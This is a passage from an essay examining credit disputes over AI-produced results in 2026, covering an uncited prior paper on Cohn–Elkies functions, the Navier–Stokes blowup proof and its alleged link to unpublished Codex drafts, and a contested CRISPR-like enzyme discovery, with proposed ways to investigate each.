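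A new theorem can also contain an older idea presented as new. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a mathematician criticizes an OpenAI paper on Cohn–Elkies functions, which help to show how densely spheres can fill space. OpenAI's paper presents its use of the Mellin transform, a standard tool, as its first innovation. A paper published ten years earlier had used the transform prominently for the same functions, but OpenAI's paper doesn't cite it. The critic says the older paper was surely in the training data and sees no other explanation for the similar passages in the two papers.

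The missing citation is a serious fault, especially in such a small field. The model may plausibly have recalled the earlier work, or it may have looked it up if it could search the web while it worked. The Mellin transform is also familiar enough that a mathematician might think of using it independently. A close match in wording or notation would be stronger evidence of copying than the use of the same transform.

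OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months before the 722 manuscripts, argues that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that people shouldn't claim authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI. This principle covers whether a person or a model wrote the argument, but not how much of it came from earlier mathematicians, which was the problem with the Cohn–Elkies paper.

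### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A literature search can't find unpublished work. If such work reaches a model or the people who run it, a result derived from that work can look new to every outsider. In September 2026, this possibility led to a dispute over one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The $1 million prize problem is whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

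Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been doing similar work and had obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, also with a smooth outside force. They hadn't published the result, but Buckmaster says they had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
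|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training the internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and starts its own attempt |
| September 5 | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | The Lean check finishes, and OpenAI talks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster announces the Euler result |
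| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* quotes Buckmaster calling OpenAI's use of an outside force "a bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that approach. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions. By his account, OpenAI said the model didn't look up user data, but the company didn't answer when he asked again about training. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and wasn't accusing anyone, and he called for an independent investigation.

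OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem. It says that its own proofs are significantly different, and that its agents solved the version of the Euler problem that has no outside force.

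On September 8, the company wrote that it thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. A day later it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months couldn't possibly have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

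The second statement is much stronger, but it covers less. Its two-month period starts in early July, so it includes the Euler result of August 15. Buckmaster describes most of a year of slower work before that, and the earlier drafts may have contained the idea of using a smooth force. The statement also doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts.

### Does the shared method point to a leak?

The method was public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it over several years, and Buckmaster credits them with the ideas that made his approach possible. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found those papers without Buckmaster's drafts.

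The official problem also has four versions, two of which allow an outside force. OpenAI says that it assigned those two and the other two to separate groups of agents. A human mathematician has to choose one approach, and most had chosen a different one. A company with thousands of agents can try them all, so its use of an unpopular approach is weaker evidence of a leak than another person suddenly adopting that approach would be.

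The rumor did help OpenAI, by the company's own account, because it prompted the attempt. News that somebody has solved a problem suggests that a solution is within reach and makes the cost easier to justify. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. If the rumor mentioned a smooth force, it also gave away part of the method. Live Science quotes Terence Tao's warning that even a rumor can now trigger a huge AI effort to finish somebody else's project, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

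OpenAI's own records could distinguish between these possibilities:

| Possible route | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Somebody at OpenAI passed on the method | All prompts with their times, and staff messages about the rumor |
| The model trained on the drafts | The list of training data, and the data settings on both mathematicians' accounts |
| Somebody opened the drafts directly | Access logs for the stored Codex sessions |
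| The agents found the method in published papers | The pages they opened before one of them first proposed it |

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. That would help show whether the prompts drew on the pair's work, but not whether the model was trained on it. Live Science notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual or under a business agreement, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on his drafts.

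An investigator could also test whether the model assigns a higher probability to unusual phrases from the drafts than an earlier version does, as it might if it had trained on them. This kind of test, called membership inference, works better on text that the model saw repeatedly, and the pair may have submitted the same passages many times over months of using Codex. The investigator would need drafts that have stayed private, because a model trained after September could have learned the published proof.

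Even with a clear answer about the drafts, the credit would be divided, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the method, Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to solve the forced Euler problem, and OpenAI's system completed the Navier–Stokes proof.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme

A similar dispute began in biology the same month. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026, CNN) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work from the University of Copenhagen, where he did his doctoral research. His team had shared that work with Claude.

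Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times.

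If both of Anthropic's statements are correct, they rule out the two most obvious ways the conversations could have reached the agents. But they don't address Mestre's main suggestion. A biologist who chose the databases, or told the agents which kind of pattern to look for, could have done much of the work of discovery without seeing the Copenhagen team's conversations. The full prompts, and a record of which results people selected for further study, would show how much guidance the agents had.

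Independent rediscovery is also more plausible here than in many other cases, because the agents could search databases that contained the DNA sequences. Two groups that search the same data for systems like CRISPR may well find the same one. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the agents on the same databases with a more general prompt and counting how often they report the enzyme. It would have to use a model trained before the announcement and block the model's access to the web.

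The Copenhagen team could help by giving the dates of its conversations with Claude. If the team first described the system after the model's training ended, the model can't have learned about it in training, and investigators would only need to look at access logs and the people who ran the search.
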